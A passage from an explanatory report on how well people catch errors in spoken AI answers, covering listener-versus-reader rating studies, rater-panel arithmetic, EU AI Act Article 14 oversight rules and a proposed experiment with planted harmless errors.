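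Raters who do listen may be checking something other than truth. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), trained listeners compared synthetic voices in Indian languages. One of their criteria was "hallucinations", but this meant skipped words and unintended sounds, so a voice that read a false sentence perfectly would pass on that criterion.

### Whether listeners and readers choose the same answers

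Cho and colleagues had people read or listen to GPT‑4's answers to 80 questions and rate them. Ratings for correctness were almost identical, at 1.97 out of 2 for readers and 1.99 for listeners. Nearly all the answers seem to have been accurate, so these ratings aren't evidence that listeners catch errors as well as readers do. Listeners found the answers harder to understand and were much less happy with their length, usually because they were too long.

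*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. The study used 100 prompts from real conversations, each with two chatbot answers, and 94 people rated both answers from 1 to 100. Half the group read the answers and half heard them in a synthetic voice. Listeners had to play each recording through once and could then replay it. About nine readers and nine listeners rated each answer.

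Listeners and readers agreed on the better answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, hardly more than chance. This may not mean that listening changes people's preferences, because raters often disagreed within the same format too. In a later analysis of 30 prompts, two random halves of the readers picked the same winner only 54% of the time, and two halves of the listeners 56%. Half a group gives less stable results than a whole one, so these figures don't show whether the format made a difference.

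Better evidence comes from Broukhim and colleagues' statistical model of the individual ratings, which fitted significantly better when they let the effect of listening vary from prompt to prompt (p < .001). So listening does seem to change which answer people prefer, but the direction of the change depends on the prompt.

One case shows that listeners can miss a fault. The prompt asked for a six-month professional wrestling storyline. In one answer, a wrestler became champion after only three months, and the text broke off in the middle. Readers gave this answer an average score of 44.9 and the other answer 72.9, while listeners gave them 90.1 and 72.6. Listeners noticed that the recording ended abruptly. Broukhim and colleagues think they missed that the story didn't follow the six-month plan because a story's structure is hard to check during 72 seconds of narration.

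In another case, listeners were stricter than readers about an answer that recommended something light to watch, then continued into invented dialogue unrelated to the request. Readers gave it 68.4, against 66.4 for the other answer. Listeners gave it 33.7 against 75.2, probably because they couldn't skip the stray text as readers could. Listening may therefore help people notice faults that interrupt an answer, even if it makes it harder to notice faults in how the parts fit together.

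Both cases are among the three largest disagreements in the study, and about nine people rated each case in each format. The raters were choosing the answer they liked better, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

### How several raters can make up for one

If a company trains a model on people's choices between answers, an error affects the training only if raters still choose the answer that contains it. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one has a false detail. A rater who catches it picks the other answer, and a rater who misses it picks at random:

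Chance of choosing the correct answer = catch rate + (1 − catch rate) / 2

At the laboratory rates, a single reader judges correctly 76.5% of the time and a single listener 71.5%. If nine people judge independently and the majority decides, accuracy rises to about 96% for readers and 92% for listeners. A company could make up for most of the disadvantage of listening by hiring more raters, but an ordinary user can't.

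A panel of raters only works if the raters know enough. At the 9% catch rate of the busy listener in the earlier calculation, one rater would choose correctly 55% of the time and a panel of nine about 61%. Raters also aren't fully independent, because a detail that fools one person is likely to fool others. If the false answer also sounds warmer or more fluent, raters who miss the error will tend to prefer it, and a larger panel could then be more likely to choose wrongly.

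Listening also takes longer than reading. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, listeners took 136 seconds per prompt and readers took 79, so a fixed budget pays for fewer judgements when raters listen. A company could have some raters check the facts in a transcript against sources, while others judge how the answer sounds.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

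They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough for spoken answers, though, since participants in Anderl and colleagues' study believed Alexa even though they generally distrusted voice assistants.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, and it now takes effect in two stages:

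| High-risk systems | Examples | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, detecting cheating in exams | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | Toys, medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

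Most everyday use of voice assistants falls outside these groups. A speaker that answers questions about cooking isn't high-risk, but a voice agent that interviews job applicants and scores them for a recruiter probably would be. The 2026 regulation also narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. A system intended solely for user assistance or convenience doesn't count, so a voice assistant that only helps a driver find a restaurant would probably not qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026, give examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk.

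Article 14 fits only one of the three kinds of overseer, the worker who approves a high-risk system's output, because it concerns people to whom an organisation has assigned oversight. An ordinary user with a question has no such assignment. Raters who judge a model during training also fall outside the article, because it covers the period when the system is in use.

The article doesn't mention speech or text, but it requires suitable interface tools and oversight measures that match the risks and context of use. A company whose staff approved high-risk decisions only by listening might therefore have to show that they could do so effectively, and the evidence on listening would make that harder to show.

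The law already requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A second person could also help catch errors in spoken answers. If two listeners each caught 43% of errors independently, together they would catch 68%, more than the 53% caught by one reader. The real gain would be smaller, since both would tend to miss the same errors.

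### When listening is still the better choice

Comparing listeners with readers makes sense only if the listeners could have read the answer instead. Drivers can't read it safely, and people who are blind or read with great difficulty may not be able to read it at all. For them, the fair comparison is with whatever they would do without a spoken answer.

The case for using a voice assistant depends more on what it replaces than on how well people listen. In the earlier calculation, the busy listener catches 9 of the 100 errors in 1,000 answers and is misinformed 91 times. If that person would otherwise guess and be wrong 300 times, the assistant would be a large improvement despite the poor oversight. If they would otherwise wait and read the same answers at a desk, they would still miss 86 errors, so waiting would help very little. But if they would otherwise ask a pharmacist who was wrong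 10 times, the assistant would make things much worse.

Blind people already hear most written text through a screen reader. They can go back a line or have a number read out digit by digit, which they can't do with an answer that is only spoken. Saving every spoken answer as accurate text would therefore help blind and sighted users alike.

Voice may also lead people to ask more questions, because many find talking easier than typing. Correct answers and errors would then increase in the same proportion, so the extra questions help only if the answers are, on balance, worth having.

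Much spoken conversation contains little to oversee. In Gosai and colleagues' data, 40% of the prompts were casual chat and 33% were open questions, and they note that most of the exchanges had no objectively checkable answer. A missed error in small talk rarely does harm. The risk is concentrated in the smaller number of exchanges about money, medicines, travel or instructions to act. For these, it would be reasonable to show the answer on a screen or ask for a second confirmation.

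### An experiment that would measure oversight

A proper test would use a current live voice model and give people a practical job, such as assembling a piece of equipment with the assistant's help. Each person would receive about 50 answers in a session, five of them containing a planted error. The researchers could plant the errors through a search tool the assistant uses, then check the recording to confirm that the assistant said the false sentence without correcting it.

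Participants shouldn't know about the planted errors in advance. The researchers could tell them that the study is about how useful the assistant is, and that some details will be explained at the end. The errors would have to be harmless, such as a wrong part number, and the researchers would have to correct every false answer afterwards. Everyone would have a button and a spoken phrase for reporting any problem, including bad sound, so that having a way to object wouldn't reveal that errors had been planted.

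Comparing three formats would separate the possible causes. One group would hear the answers, another would read them as text that stays on the screen, and a third would read text that appears at the speed of the voice and then disappears. Half of each group would also have a second task, such as sorting parts into trays. Every group would get the same planted sentences.

| Step | What to record |
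|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answers to questions about the same facts a week earlier, hidden among many others |
| Attention and understanding | Whether the person can pick out afterwards what the assistant said |
| Noticing | An explicit objection during the conversation |
| Acting | Whether the person uses the wrong part |
| Late doubts | Corrections the person sends in the next day |

The researchers would also count objections to correct answers, so that they could calculate sensitivity and response bias. The planted errors should include contradictions as well as false facts, since listening probably affects how well people notice each kind differently.

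The study would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

Here k is the number of errors each person meets, and r is the correlation between a person's success on one error and on another. With five errors and an assumed r of 0.2, a study would need about 140 people per group to detect the laboratory difference between 53% and 43%. If the true rates were 14% and 9%, as used earlier, it would need about 230 per group, or almost 1,400 across the six groups. Testing whether the second task widens the gap would take about twice as many again if that effect were the same size.

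The same method could measure the other two kinds of oversight. For approvals, the assistant would read back a booking before making it, sometimes with the wrong date, and the researchers would count how often people said "yes". For the other kind, participants could say after each call whether they thought the booking had gone through, and the researchers could compare their answers with the software's records. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a similar process, in which live calls are followed by a separate check of whether the model completed the task.

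To test raters, a company could slip pairs of answers, one containing a planted falsehood, into ordinary rating work. Half the raters would listen and half would read, and the company would count how often each group preferred the false answer. This would probably be the cheapest of the three tests, since companies already pay people to compare answers.
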